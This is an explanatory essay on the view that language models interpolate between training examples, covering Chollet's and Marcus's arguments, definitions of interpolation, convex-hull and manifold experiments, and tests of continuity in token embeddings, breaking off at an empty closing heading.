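# Language models as interpolators: what the view explains and what it leaves out

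## The view and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people meet one through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, which answers questions, translates, summarises and writes code. Developers first train the model on one narrow task, guessing the next piece of a text. Researchers disagree about how a model trained this way can do so many things, and why it sometimes fails at things people find easy. One answer, the interpolation view, is that the model has stored its training text as a continuous space of many dimensions and handles a new prompt by filling in between things it has already seen. The view's main author is François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks.

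### Tokens, hidden states and frozen weights

Before a model reads text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. In *Text generation*, a chapter of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the sentence "The quick brown fox." becomes six numbers from a list of 32,000. The sentence has only four words and a full stop, so the tokenizer must have split one of the words. Because tokens can be pieces of words, a model with a list of about 50,000 can handle any word, including one that nobody has written before.

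The model then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. In RoBERTa, a small model that the textbook uses for practice, each hidden state has 768 numbers. The layers follow a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call the standard architecture for large language models.

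In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network reworks each token's vector separately. *Language models and the Transformer*, in *Deep Learning with R*, illustrates attention with the sentence "The train left the station on time". "Station" could mean a radio station or a space station, so the layer gives the pair "train" and "station" a high score and adds some of the vector for "train" to the vector for "station". The feed-forward network matters more than its size suggests, because attention alone only makes weighted sums. For a text of one token, a hundred attention layers in a row would amount to a single matrix multiplication.

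At the top of the stack the model turns the last hidden state, h, into a probability for every token on its list. In the small model that the textbook builds, the score of a token w is the dot product of h with that token's own vector e(w), a number that grows as the two vectors line up:

p(w | text so far) = exp(h · e(w)) / Σ exp(h · e(v)), with the sum running over all tokens v.

The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, in many small steps that each make the true next token slightly more probable. The textbook's model has 41 million weights and trains on just under a billion tokens. After training, it guesses the next token correctly about 36% of the time on text it has not seen. Most large language models have between a couple of billion and several trillion weights.

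A model's weights are fixed after training, but a prompt can still teach it in a loose sense. A model given the lines "sea otter => loutre de mer" and "peppermint => menthe poivrée", then "cheese =>", will often supply the French for cheese. Doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt is called in-context learning. Since the weights don't change, whatever happens during in-context learning happens in the hidden states.

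A base model has had only next-token training. A reasoning model has had further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and it writes out long intermediate work before it answers. OpenAI previewed an early reasoning model, o3, in December 2024. Chollet exempts reasoning models from part of his argument, though his book often uses "LLMs" without specifying which kind.

### Latent space and the manifold hypothesis

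A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. The space that contains a model's hidden states is called its latent space, and points close together in it should be similar in meaning or use. Chollet's 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* starts from an older and much simpler model, word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues at Google built in 2013. Word2vec places words close together if they often occur together. Its developers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a point near "queen", although nobody had trained the model to do that. Non-sceptics also think in these terms. AI Prospects' *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) treats latent space as the key concept for understanding current AI, and says that talk of statistical patterns and token prediction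 obscures it.

The manifold hypothesis is a claim about data. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains it using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels and each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. There are 256^784 possible grids, roughly 10^1888, and almost none of them looks like a digit. The grids that look like digits occupy a tiny, structured part of the space of possible grids. A valid 3 that is slightly altered is still recognisable as the same 3. Any two digits are connected by a path of small changes, and every image along the path looks like a digit, even where it is hard to say which one.

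A region like this is a manifold, a smooth curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. Interpolation in Chollet's sense means moving along the surface to a point between known examples. Averaging the pixels of two digits is a different operation and usually doesn't produce a digit.

According to the hypothesis, all natural data has this structure. The textbook's examples include faces, voices, the shapes of trees and "even natural language". The digit example makes the extension to language look easier than it is, because tokens are discrete and can't change gradually the way the darkness of ink can. Text can have a continuous surface only after a model has turned the tokens into vectors, so for language the hypothesis is partly a claim about what training produces.

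Chollet uses this idea to explain why training on real labels gives anything better than a lookup table, even though a network with enough weights can fit anything. A network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, which have no connection with the images, still reduces its error on the training set but does not improve at all on new images. He argues that training bends the network's curve gradually, and at some point the curve lies roughly along the data's own surface. Positions between the training examples then correspond to real intermediate cases. On this account, generalisation depends mostly on the data and only a little on the network, and it requires training examples that cover the surface densely.

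### The view at full strength

On this view, a language model is a very large curve fitted to text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) explains how literally this can be taken. In a feed-forward network whose units output max(0, z), the most common kind, the space of inputs divides into flat-sided regions, and inside region k the entire network computes f(x) = A_k x + b_k, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. The regions join without gaps but with kinks, so the curve is continuous but not strictly smooth. This is true of any such network, even one that has learned to do something perfectly, so it doesn't tell us which problems a network will get right. Chollet's more substantive claims are about what the curve stores and how a prompt retrieves it.

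Chollet's 2023 essay compares a language model to a database, with two differences. First, the model is a "continuous, interpolative kind of database", so a user can retrieve points between the entries and get back more than anyone put in, though some of it will be false or meaningless. Second, the model stores millions of programs as well as facts. Chollet calls these vector programs, which are functions that transform text, such as rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Part of the prompt works as the address of a program and the rest as its input.

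This picture's popularity is easy to understand, because it gives a single explanation for the range of things a model can do and for why rewording a question changes the answer. It also explains confident falsehoods, since a point halfway between two facts need not be a fact. The essay offers it as one mental model among several. The third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* makes a stronger claim. It describes a language model as a static store that can only retrieve, and says its success on a problem has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity".

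Taken apart, the view makes at least six claims that an experiment could count against.

1. The space of text is continuous. A small move in latent space changes the meaning a little, and a point midway between two others has an intermediate meaning. If stretches of the space between good sentences turned out to hold nonsense, this would be in trouble.
2. Outputs derive from similar training examples. The textbook tells its readers never to expect more than "crude interpolation between its training samples". If so, one should be able to trace a model's answer to training text that resembles the prompt.
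3. A prompt fetches a stored program. Examples in the prompt select a function that the model already had, and teach it nothing.
4. Success follows familiarity and not complexity. A hard problem that people have discussed a thousand times online should come out right, and a trivial one with no close relative in the training text should fail.
5. Models do not learn exact step-by-step algorithms. Chollet's example is addition, where he expects a good approximation that keeps making mistakes.
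6. No new program comes into being at the time of use. A base model can reapply what it memorised in training but cannot assemble the pieces into something new for the problem in front of it.

Some of these claims could be true and others false, though Chollet often argues from one to the next. The step from the first to the fifth is the weakest. He reasons that a chain of continuous transformations suits perception but not discrete logic. That may be so, but he grants in the same chapter that one can embed discrete programs in a continuous surface, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of separate points. Continuity alone therefore does not rule out an exact algorithm, and only experiments can settle whether training would ever find one.

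The sources conflict on the sixth claim. *Deep Learning with Python* states that classic deep learning models have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time". Yet the publisher's overview of an earlier chapter, Manning's *Language models and the Transformer*, describes vector programs as things "that can be recombined at inference time". The overview is not Chollet's own text and may be careless, but it shows how easily a reader can take the database picture to support the opposite of his conclusion.

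### Marcus's even numbers and Chollet's three grades

The argument is older than language models. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Gary Marcus, then at New York University, criticized a school of psychology that hoped to explain the mind with neural networks and no rules. He trained small networks, with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, to copy a ten-digit binary number, a task known as the identity function. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned the task, but one trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on the odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, or the order of the examples did not help. The people he asked informally about a five-digit version all copied the last 1.

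He could also say why. The standard training rule changes the weight from unit a to output unit j by

learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × activation of a.

If the last input digit is 0 in every example, its unit's activation is always 0. The weight update is a product that includes this activation, so the weights leading out of that unit never change. The last output unit is trained only on the target 0. It learns only from its own errors, so it gains nothing from the other nine output units having learned to copy.

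Marcus defined the "training space" as the set of inputs whose every feature value has appeared somewhere in training. Informally, he called success inside it interpolation and success outside it extrapolation. He considered the network's wrong answer a perfectly reasonable induction from the examples, since the last digit of the output had never been 1 in training, though people make a different induction.

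How much of this applies to language models is less clear than Marcus has since suggested. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that they approximate the function of how people use language, that approximating a function is not the same as learning it, and that today's networks still break down far from their training data. But the 1998 proof depends on how the networks encoded their input. In another of his experiments, a network trained on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" could not complete "a blicket is a", because each word had its own unit and the unit for "blicket" had never been active during training. A language model represents "blicket" with tokens that appeared many times in its training data, and it processes all tokens with the same weights. By Marcus's definition, the word would seem to lie inside the training space. He argued in 1998 that some features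 will always fall outside that space, however the input is encoded, and that may well be true, but it does not identify which problems a given language model will fail.

Chollet published his version, *The limitations of deep learning*, on the Keras blog in May 2017. He compared a network to a person uncrumpling a paper ball, one small movement per layer, until the tangled surface lies flat. He also predicted that no amount of data would let a deep learning model read the description of a software product and write the code for it. People now routinely use models to produce working software from descriptions, so the prediction has failed, at least as he worded it. A defender can answer that most of the code people ask for resembles code that already exists, which makes the dispute about how familiar the requested code is.

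The 2017 essay divided generalisation into two grades, local and extreme. By the third edition of the book there were three.

Local generalisation is the ability to handle known unknowns, meaning kinds of variation that the designers expected and the training data covers thoroughly, such as new camera angles in photographs of cats and dogs. Chollet holds that interpolation can achieve only this grade. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle unknown unknowns within one wide domain. His examples are a car that can drive itself safely in any situation on the road and a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation, which humans are capable of, is the ability to adapt to situations unlike any before with little or no new data. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people worked out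 the physics and needed only a few. The grades are useful because they describe how far a system generalises, not just whether it does. They are hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because someone must first establish what counts as new to it.

Chollet has changed his view on one point, as the programmer Simon Willison's dated collection of his remarks shows. In February 2024 Chollet wrote that language models "work via memorization and interpolation". In December of that year, after o3 did well on a set of puzzles he had designed to resist memorisation, he credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown. He attributes the difference to test-time adaptation, which is search, reasoning or weight updates that a system performs while working on a problem. His sixth claim therefore now applies only to base models.

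### Who disagrees, and about what

The interpolation view describes how language models work and predicts which prompts will succeed. Readers often confuse it with the charge that the models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Freeborn traces to Bender and colleagues in 2021. According to that charge, models produce fluent language without understanding what any of it is about. A pocket calculator adds without error and understands nothing, so a model that had learned exact addition would weaken Chollet's fifth claim but not the parrot charge. Chollet believes something close to both. He argues that models lack the bodily experience on which human understanding rests, but his six claims do not depend on that argument.

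Marcus is the other well-known proponent of the view, although he prefers the term "function approximation". As a remedy, he proposes combining neural networks with the explicit rules of older AI.

Others accept interpolation as part of the explanation. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often learn real regularities in their subject, but in fragments that work locally and seldom extend far past the training data. He discusses networks in general and deliberately leaves language models for separate treatment, so his view is more a suggestion about them than a finding. Chollet's textbook takes a somewhat similar view when it calls interpolation "the tip of the iceberg" of generalisation, though it attributes the other kinds of generalisation to humans.

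A third group objects to the word "interpolation". Balestriero and colleagues, whose 2021 argument Freeborn reports, define it as prediction inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With a hundred or more dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside that region, so by their definition nearly everything a deep network does is extrapolation. Chollet replies that the relevant region is the manifold. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since the same prediction can lie outside the hull and still be close to the manifold.

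## Four meanings of interpolation

Both sides of that dispute can be right because they use "interpolation" to mean different things, and researchers use it in at least two other ways. Suppose a thermometer reads 10 degrees at noon and 14 degrees at two o'clock, and someone draws a straight line through the readings to estimate 12 degrees at one o'clock. The line fits both readings exactly. One o'clock lies between the two known times. Every temperature along the line between the readings is believable. The estimate also gives both readings equal weight because they are equally close. These four properties usually occur together when the input is a single number, so one word is enough, but when the input is hundreds of numbers, some of the properties can hold without the others.

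### Fitting the training data exactly

In learning theory, a model interpolates if it makes no errors on its training data, a condition theorists call the interpolation regime. A model can memorise its training data in this way and still make useful predictions. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) gives an old example, the nearest-neighbour method, which stores every training example and gives a new case the answer of the closest stored one. The method is always right about its training data, because the closest stored case to a training example is that example itself. With unlimited data and some assumptions about smoothness, its expected error on new cases is at most twice that of the best possible rule.

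An exact fit says little about how good those predictions are. Suppose each training answer is a true value plus random noise of variance σ². A model that fits the answers exactly has copied the noise. If someone collects fresh answers for the same inputs, the model's expected squared error is

σ² (noise in the fresh answers) + σ² (noise copied from the old ones) = 2σ².

Shalizi points out that this figure is the same for every model that fits exactly. Such models differ only on inputs missing from the training data, and the argument about language models concerns those inputs. An exact fit also does not require a large network. Yousefzadeh (2022) notes in *Over-parameterization* that a straight line separating two groups of points has no training error either.

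Testing this sense on a language model means running the model over its training text and measuring the error. That requires access to the text, which many developers keep private. One good reason to expect an error well above zero is that the same words can be followed by different words. If "she opened the" appears four times in the training data, three times before "door" and once before "letter", the best a model can do from those three words alone is to give "door" a probability of 3/4 and "letter" 1/4. Its average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next word, is then about 0.56.

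Longer contexts are mostly unique, so a model could in principle memorise what follows each one, but memorising usually takes repetition, and a model trained on a vast amount of text encounters most passages only once or a few times. On the first encounter, it predicts the passage before training has adjusted any weights to it, so its training error there is an error on new text. Room to memorise is also limited. The small textbook model described above, for example, was trained on more than twenty tokens of text per weight.

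Language models do memorise some passages. Freeborn cites attacks that extracted training text from them word for word, but adds that such snippets are extremely rare relative to the models' overall behaviour. In the learning-theory sense, then, most of what a language model does is probably not interpolation. Chollet never claimed that it was, so this doesn't count against him.

### Lying inside the convex hull

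A new point x lies inside the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) bases its definition of interpolation on the hull condition, which concerns only where the data lie. The paper distinguishes this from zero training error, which is a property of a model.

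New points rarely meet the condition in high dimensions. Laura Ruis (2021) uses a square to explain why in a blog post with the same title. Suppose two numbers can each be anything from 0 to 3, and the training points are the corners of the square where both numbers are between 1 and 2. A random new point has a 1 in 9 chance of landing inside that square. With three numbers, the square becomes a cube and the chance is 1 in 27. With ten, it is 1 in 59,049.

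The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues use replaces the corners with N random points from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new random point falls inside the hull goes to 0 if N is below

2^(d/2) / d

and, as they state it, to 1 if N is above. For d = 100 this threshold is about 1.1 × 10^13, or 11 trillion points. For d = 1,000 it is about 3.3 × 10^147. A hidden state in RoBERTa has 768 numbers, which gives about 5 × 10^112.

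These figures are best read as minimums. The older proof behind the theorem addresses a slightly different question, whether any of the random points lies inside the hull of the others. It supports the claim that a new point falls outside when N is below the threshold, but it does not show that a larger N is enough. The formula also describes the limit as d grows, and it is far too low for small d. With seven dimensions it gives fewer than two points, but in simulations with Gaussian (bell-curve) data, it takes about 250 points for a new one to have an even chance of falling inside the hull.

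The shape of the data also matters. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid, in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, picked random corners of a d-dimensional cube and asked how much of the cube their convex hull fills. This setup favors interpolation, since the known points are at the extremes and the new ones can be anywhere inside. The hull goes from filling almost none of the cube to almost all of it at about 1.213^d corners. That is only about 240 million corners for d = 100, but around 10^84 for d = 1,000, which is more points than any training set will ever contain.

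Real data might fall inside the hull more often than random points do, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three collections of images: MNIST's digits, the small colour photographs of CIFAR, and ImageNet, with about a million training photographs. Almost every test image fell outside the hull, even when they used a patch of only 147 pixels. They then tested the vectors inside ResNet18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, which represents each picture with 512 numbers. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images.

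| Data | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The MNIST figure of 14% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points. With all 512 numbers, the shares cannot be higher, because extra coordinates can move a point out of a hull but never into one. Training did not reliably increase the share of test images inside the hull. When random weights were used to map the raw pixels to 512 numbers and 30 were again kept, 15% of CIFAR and 22% of ImageNet test images fell inside, more than with the trained network.

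Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far test images lie outside the convex hull of the training set. Every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull in pixel space. For CIFAR-10 this remained true in a trained network's last 64-dimensional layer. But the farthest CIFAR-10 image was only about 3,500 units from the hull, compared with 13,621 units across the hull and an average of 4,838 units between two training images. Random points would have been much farther away. Yousefzadeh therefore separates moderate extrapolation, such as recognising a new picture of a shoe after training on shoes, from leaving the model's subject, such as using that model to look for tumours in liver scans. People who say that neural networks cannot extrapolate usually mean the second kind.

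All of this evidence concerns images and synthetic points. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies the conclusion to the model behind a chatbot by citing Balestriero and colleagues, who tested no text. No one seems to have published a hull test on a language model's hidden states. Anyone with the training text could run one easily enough, and because hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, almost everything would very likely fall outside the hull.

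The hull definition also tells us very little, as Marcus's binary numbers show. A ten-digit binary number is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner lies inside the hull of the others. By this definition, the network was extrapolating both on the new even numbers that, by Freeborn's account, it got right and on the odd numbers that it got wrong. The definition therefore misses the difference that the experiment was about. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to performance, since networks that do very well are nearly always working outside the hull, and they call for a better geometrical definition.

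### Moving along a learned manifold

Chollet's definition replaces the hull with the manifold. Data on a low-dimensional manifold can still fall outside the hull of the training points. Balestriero and colleagues tested this by drawing points from a one-dimensional curve that wound through a space of d dimensions. The number of training points needed for a given chance of a new point landing inside the hull still grew exponentially with d. When the data lay in a flat slice of four dimensions, adding further dimensions around it made no difference. The number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, which can be the whole space even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve.

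A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, and any set of points on it forms the corners of a polygon. A new point on the circle always lies outside that polygon, however many corners the polygon has, but it also lies between two known points along the circle. The experiment therefore shows that having data on a low-dimensional manifold does not ensure that new points fall inside the hull, but it is not evidence against Chollet's definition.

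Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for the manifold directly in networks trained to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Bonnasse-Gahot froze each trained network and trained an autoencoder on its last hidden layer, which had 128 units. The autoencoder, a second network, compressed each vector to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then tried to rebuild it. Feeding the rebuilt vectors back into the frozen classifier showed how much the compression had lost. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In those four or eight coordinates, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, while with 16 about half did.

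Whether a point counts as interpolation therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Yousefzadeh checked a 64-dimensional layer, found every test image outside the hull of the training images, and concluded that there was no trace of a manifold on which the network interpolates. But this check used the layer's own coordinates, and as the circle shows, a hull in those coordinates can miss points on a curved surface.

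Balestriero and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust compressed coordinates. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the rest, and ran eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions. All eight methods lost that information and made it look as if there were more interpolation than there was. Bonnasse-Gahot partly answers this concern by showing that the classifier still works on vectors rebuilt from the few coordinates, so those coordinates keep what the classifier needs. This is a good check, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses those coordinates to reach its answer.

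The manifold definition also has a gap. A new point on a curve is plainly between two others, but on a surface with several dimensions, one can draw a smooth path to any point, including one far from all the training data. Chollet narrows this gap by requiring dense training data, especially near the boundaries between categories, but he gives no figure for how dense it must be.

For language models, the manifold sense is partly testable. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports an experiment that moved the input vectors gradually from one text to another and checked whether the model's output stayed between its values at the two ends. In about 20% of cases, the output fell outside that range by more than 0.05, which a simple interpolation model cannot explain. But Chollet's interpolation follows the manifold, and a straight path between two inputs may leave it, so he could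 accept this result and keep his view. Ruling that out would require locating the manifold before running the test.

### Predicting from similar cases

In the remaining sense, a model interpolates if it reaches its answer by comparing the new case with known cases and giving the closest ones the most weight. The nearest-neighbour method is the simplest version, and it also fits its training data exactly. Averaging the ten nearest neighbours relies just as much on similarity but usually does not fit the training data exactly, because it blends each training example's answer with nine others. Neither method needs the new case to be inside the hull.

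This sense matters most for Chollet's argument. His claims that outputs derive from similar training examples and that success follows familiarity are about similarity, and either could be false even if every hidden state lay on a smooth manifold.

Bonnasse-Gahot found some support for it in the image networks. A statistical model predicted whether the network would classify each test image correctly, using the 16-number coordinates, in which about half the test images lay inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image was the better predictor, and hull membership added little reliable information. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified than an image just outside the hull with a training image nearby. The link between distance and error was also stronger in the more accurate networks. The simpler type of network on CIFAR-10 did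 not fit this pattern for some measures of distance, but those networks performed poorly anyway.

A link between distance and error does not prove that a network works by comparing cases. People also make more mistakes on badly written digits, and a program that followed exact rules about strokes and loops would probably do the same. To show that similarity is the mechanism, we need a case where similarity and a rule give different answers.

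Researchers can run such tests on language models by checking whether accuracy falls as a prompt gets farther from the training text. They can also use formulas from kernel methods to try to reproduce a model's output as a weighted sum of training examples. For both tests, they must first define similarity between two pieces of text.

### When the claim can fail

An experiment by Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, shows what goes wrong if nobody makes that decision. They trained a small transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model beginnings that break the ordering rule, such as abaa, which could not appear in the training data. The model could still obey the counting rule, in this case by adding bb. With rule-breaking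 beginnings eight letters long, it did so 43.7% of the time, compared with zero before training.

Suppose the model correctly completes abaa with bb. Whether this was interpolation depends on which training strings count as close. If distance means the number of letters that differ, the nearest legal beginning is aaaa, one letter away. Its continuation is bbbb, which would break the counting rule after abaa, so the model did not copy the nearest neighbour. If distance ignores the order of the letters, the nearest beginning is aaab, which also needs bb, and the success looks like a clear case of interpolation. Someone who picks the measure after seeing the answer can always pick one that makes a success look like interpolation. If the model fails, the same person can say that abaa was too far from the training data.

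The trick is even easier with a model's own hidden states. Under the scoring formula in the previous section, two prompts that get the same confident answer have last hidden states that line up with the same token vector. The states are similar partly because the answers are the same, so their similarity cannot explain how the model found the answer. The image results have a milder form of this problem. Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance in the layer just before the decision, where the network has already sorted the images into clusters, and an image that is ambiguous to the network tends to land between clusters and far from everything else.

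Researchers can make an interpolation claim falsifiable by specifying in advance the representation, the similarity measure and how far a case must be from the training data before performance should drop. The representation could be the raw text, a separate model's vectors or an early layer of the model itself, but it should not depend on the answer.

*Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports a test close to this standard, in which a small language model learned to add and multiply binary numbers. With a random split, nearly every test problem has a close relative in the training data, so filling gaps might be enough. The experimenters therefore removed whole neighbourhoods from training. Removing problems that resembled a chosen pair of numbers digit by digit hardly affected the results. Removing problems whose numbers were close in value lowered accuracy on them by 4 to 6 percentage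 points in both addition and multiplication. A prediction based on similarity of digits would therefore have failed, while one based on similarity of value would have got the direction right, though a drop of 4 to 6 points is small if the model really depends on its neighbours.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) includes distance in its definition. It starts from the training support, the texts that could occur in training, and considers all the models that agree perfectly on those texts. U(δ) is the largest disagreement between any two of these models on a text at most δ away from the support. Interpolation is the case δ = 0, where the models cannot disagree. Farther from the support, the training data alone no longer determine what a model will do.

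Reizinger and colleagues saw such disagreement in practice. They trained two more models on the a's and b's, one with extra data that encouraged the counting rule and one with extra data that undermined it. All three models reached the same error on ordinary test strings but behaved very differently on the broken ones. A low test error therefore cannot show whether a model has learned the counting rule. The support is known exactly for the a's and b's, but nobody can list it for a model trained on much of the internet. Whoever applies the definition must also still choose a distance.

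The sharpest tests use tasks in which the closest known cases, by any ordinary measure of distance, lead to the wrong answer. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, so changing just one input always changes the answer.

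## Whether a model's space of text is continuous

Any measure of similarity between texts depends on meaningful distances. Chollet's first claim is that small moves in latent space change the meaning only a little and that midpoints have intermediate meanings. This goes well beyond what mathematics guarantees. A network's output is a continuous function of its input vectors, so a small enough change in the vectors will always have a small effect. But the change may have to be far smaller than the gap between two words, and a midpoint may have no meaning.

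### Word arithmetic

A widely used version of word2vec, the model behind the "king" and "queen" example, gives each word w a vector v(w) and each possible neighbour c a second vector u(c). When c occurs near w in the training text, training raises the dot product v(w) · u(c). It also picks some words at random and lowers the dot products of their u vectors with v(w). Two words with similar neighbours get similar adjustments, so their v vectors end up close together. The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" are close because both words occur near "cup" and "drink", even if "coffee" and "tea" never appear in the same sentence.

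This also explains the arithmetic. After training, v(w) · u(c) is roughly the logarithm of how much more often w and c occur together than they would by chance, minus a constant. Subtracting one word from another therefore gives

(v(king) − v(queen)) · u(c) ≈ log [ p(c near king) / p(c near queen) ].

Suppose "he" is ten times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and ten times as likely near "man" as near "woman". If the two ratios also match for other neighbouring words, then king − queen roughly equals man − woman, so king − man + woman roughly equals queen.

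Here is an example with invented vectors of two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for maleness. Let man = (1, 4), woman = (1, 1), king = (6, 5) and queen = (7, 2). Then

king − man + woman = (6 − 1 + 1, 5 − 4 + 1) = (6, 2),

which is 1 unit from queen and 3 from king. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a tidy interpretation.

The usual test excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Suppose "woman" were at (1, 3), closer to "man". The sum would be (6, 4), which is 1 unit from "king" and about 2.2 from "queen", but the test would discard "king" and return "queen". This often happens with real vectors, because "man" and "woman" have such similar neighbours that swapping them barely moves the point. The arithmetic is therefore better evidence that the point moves in the right direction than that it lands near the right word.

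We also can't use word2vec to find out what lies between two words, because all we can do with a point between them is look up the nearest word. A language model can take such a point as input and continue the text, which makes the claim about midpoints testable.

### Inputs between words

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* describes two ways of giving a model in-between inputs without retraining it. The simpler way skips the table that turns tokens into vectors and feeds in a blend:

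x = (1 − s) · e(apples) + s · e(bananas), with s running from 0 to 1.

The experimenters asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, whether this blend was red. Its answer moved smoothly from yes to no as the blend went from apples to bananas. When they asked whether the blend was a fruit, the answer was yes throughout. They also asked for the blend's most common colour, and several models answered "green" near the middle. The experimenters take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation may be that both fruits can be green, so green becomes the most likely answer when support is split between red and yellow.

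The transitions were less gradual than these examples suggest. The experimenters took 50 pairs of objects, asked yes-or-no questions about them and moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. If the path has length 1, an even change would have a steepness of 1 throughout. The steepness at the steepest part averaged about 6, and about 9 in Llama 2 and Phi 3. Some of this may be noise, because many questions had the same answer for both objects, and a small fluctuation in a nearly flat line counts as steep. But some outputs left the range between the endpoints, as described above, so smooth blending is at best a rough description.

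The other way is to give a token a fractional duration. Attention adds up vectors from the tokens in a text, and the experimenters multiplied each token's weight by a duration d:

y = Σ dₖ aₖ vₖ / Σ dₖ aₖ,

where vₖ is the vector that token k passes on and aₖ is its attention weight before normalisation. They also moved the tokens' positions closer together so that no gaps remained. If every duration is 1, this is the ordinary model.

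They then asked how many fruits the phrase "apple apple apple apple" mentions, while shortening the duration of the four words. Llama 3's answer fell from 4 to 3, 2 and finally 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, the six models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration made no difference. In another test, when they shortened the 13 in 24 + 13, the first digit of Llama 2's answer changed from 3 to 2, as if it were adding a one-digit number. Five of the models behaved this way in 77% to 90% of the sums they could do, but Llama 3 did so in only 26%. It reads a two-digit number as a single token, so there were no separate digits to shorten.

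These results show that models respond in an orderly way to inputs that never occurred in training, but they are weaker evidence about meaning. Shortening the four apples reduces their share of the attention, so a model that estimates quantity partly from that share would count fewer of them.

### Irregular tokens

Blending two tokens is most informative if the space around them is regular. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested for this regularity in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, using the tables of input vectors in four open models.

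Their test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. If the tokens lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions, this number N(r) grows roughly as r^d. Doubling the distance doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log N(r) ≈ d · log r + constant.

The slope is the dimension of the space near that token. The researchers rejected the manifold hypothesis for a token if the slope changed with distance by more than chance would explain, at a significance threshold of one in a thousand. They also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall with distance but not rise. A thick carpet's apparent dimension falls in the same way, since the carpet is a three-dimensional tangle to an ant but looks flat from across the room.

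| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Failures of the looser test, at short and long distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 and 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 and 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 and 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 and 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test. The others may still be irregular, because the test can reject a smooth surface but can't confirm one. The variation between tokens is probably stronger evidence against the hypothesis. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in GPT-2 the estimated dimension at short distances is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

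Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Some that fail the looser test, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Robinson and colleagues conclude that a model's response to a prompt containing an irregular token will probably be less stable than its response to a prompt with the same meaning but no such token. Swapping one word for a synonym could have a large effect. They support this by proving that irregularities in the input persist in the output of a typical transformer if the context is long enough and the tokens occupy few enough dimensions. On their stricter estimates of dimension, Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions but GPT-2 and Llemma do not. They didn't swap words in real prompts and measure the replies, so irregular tokens are only a possible cause of the sensitivity to wording that users notice.

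The result counts against treating the token table as a smooth map of meanings, but less against Chollet's claim, which concerns whole texts. In normal use a model never receives a point between two rows of the table, so little in training would make the table smooth.

### Hidden states between texts

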